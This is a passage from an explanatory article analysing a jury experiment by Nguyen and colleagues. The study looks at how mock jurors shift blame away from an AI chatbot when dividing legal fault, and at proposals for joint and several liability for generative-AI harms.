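Nguyen and colleagues call such a shift "blame leakage" and measured it in two ways, allowing a small margin for rounding. Under the stricter measure, the deployer should absorb the AI's whole share. The deployer failed to do so in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, or 73 percent. The victim alone gained blame in 23 of these, the user alone in 31, and both in 17.

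The other measure counts only shifts that go beyond proportional rescaling, so it includes Juror 3 but not Juror 2. It can't be applied to two answers that had put all the fault on the AI. Among the remaining 95 answers, 26 (27 percent) still showed a shift to the victim or the user.

The 73 percent depends on a moral and legal judgment that the company should answer for everything its AI does. The researchers support this judgment with the comparisons to employees and products, but don't fully commit to it. They wrote the kidnapping and weight-loss cases so that the deployer had not contributed to the harm, and about a quarter of the 97 answers came from these cases. A participant who did not move the AI's share to an apparently innocent company may have been right. The 27 percent is better evidence that some people shift blame in a way that is hard to justify.

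No comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so even that figure may partly reflect people who would have changed their minds anyway. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers showed participants their earlier answers.

In a real trial, the verdict form would not list the AI, so jurors would not write down a share of fault for it, and nobody could see where that share went. Jurors might also hear more from the judge. Participants in the experiment were told that an AI can't bear fault, but not who, if anyone, must answer for what it does. One participant in the weight-loss case decided without help to give the AI's share to its maker. If a judge instructed jurors that a company is responsible for its chatbot's conduct, more of them might do the same, which would be easy to test.

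In most chatbot suits, the user and the victim are the same person. In a case like Ruth's, blame that shifted to either one in the experiment would fall on the plaintiff. In Florida, she could lose the whole award if that pushed her share of the blame past half. The experiment treated the user and the victim as separate people, so it is closer to the cases of Jane Doe and Suzanne Adams, who were harmed by other people who had used ChatGPT.

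### Blaming a machine without seeing a mind in it

People might blame an AI because they think it has a mind. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by asking participants how far the AI systems they use every day can plan and control themselves, and how far those systems can feel pain and pleasure. The fault participants assigned to the AI was only weakly correlated with the first set of ratings (0.12) and the second (0.11), and both results were compatible with no relationship.

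Two-thirds of the participants gave everyday AI the lowest possible rating for feeling, so the ratings varied little and any correlation was harder to detect. They were also rating the AI they knew, not the one that had deleted the neighbour's records. Still, the results count against the idea that only people who think of AI as a person will blame it. Some participants applied the test of reasonable care to the AI as they would to a person.

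The experiment did not measure whether participants believed that AI is logical, accurate or impartial, so its results do not show how that belief affects blame. A juror who holds it might blame the user more, assuming that the machine must have received bad instructions, or blame the company more for selling a machine that fell short of what machines are supposed to be.

### Who pays when one party can't

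The third phase tested whether participants would adjust their findings once they saw the financial consequences. Under one American rule, a victim with any fault gets nothing, and under another, a victim with 50 percent or more of the fault gets nothing. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any defendant at fault, though some states limit this to defendants with more than half the fault.

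Participants' answers rarely crossed these thresholds. Among those who learned about such a rule, 10 of 258 answers crossed one, compared with 3 of 131 among those who learned only about rules without thresholds. One participant lowered the victim's share from 50 to 49 percent, which raised the compensation from nothing to $51,000, and otherwise gave the same explanation as before. Another raised a company's share from 10 percent to exactly 51, the level at which it could have to pay the whole award, and justified this by assuming that the company had given assurances that were not in the story.

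Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability whenever two or more parties deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and together cause one harm. Under Juror 3's division, if each defendant owed only its own share and the editor had no money, the author would collect $30,000 from the company. Under the proposed rule, he could collect $75,000. Oregon and Nevada already make similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution.

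They take the small number of crossings as a sign that jurors would not invent fault in innocent companies to get victims paid. This is plausible, but there was a small average shift of 3.9 percentage points in the victim's favour across all the rules, and the experiment was too small to rule out a larger effect for any one rule. The researchers also acknowledge that the proposal could be hard on small companies, which might have to pay a careless user's share as well as their own.

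The proposal does not address blame that has shifted to the victim. Juror 3's author would still be $15,000 worse off than Juror 1's. It would help someone like Ruth, who is both user and victim, only if she sued two companies and one couldn't pay. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that the company that can't pay may be the chatbot company.
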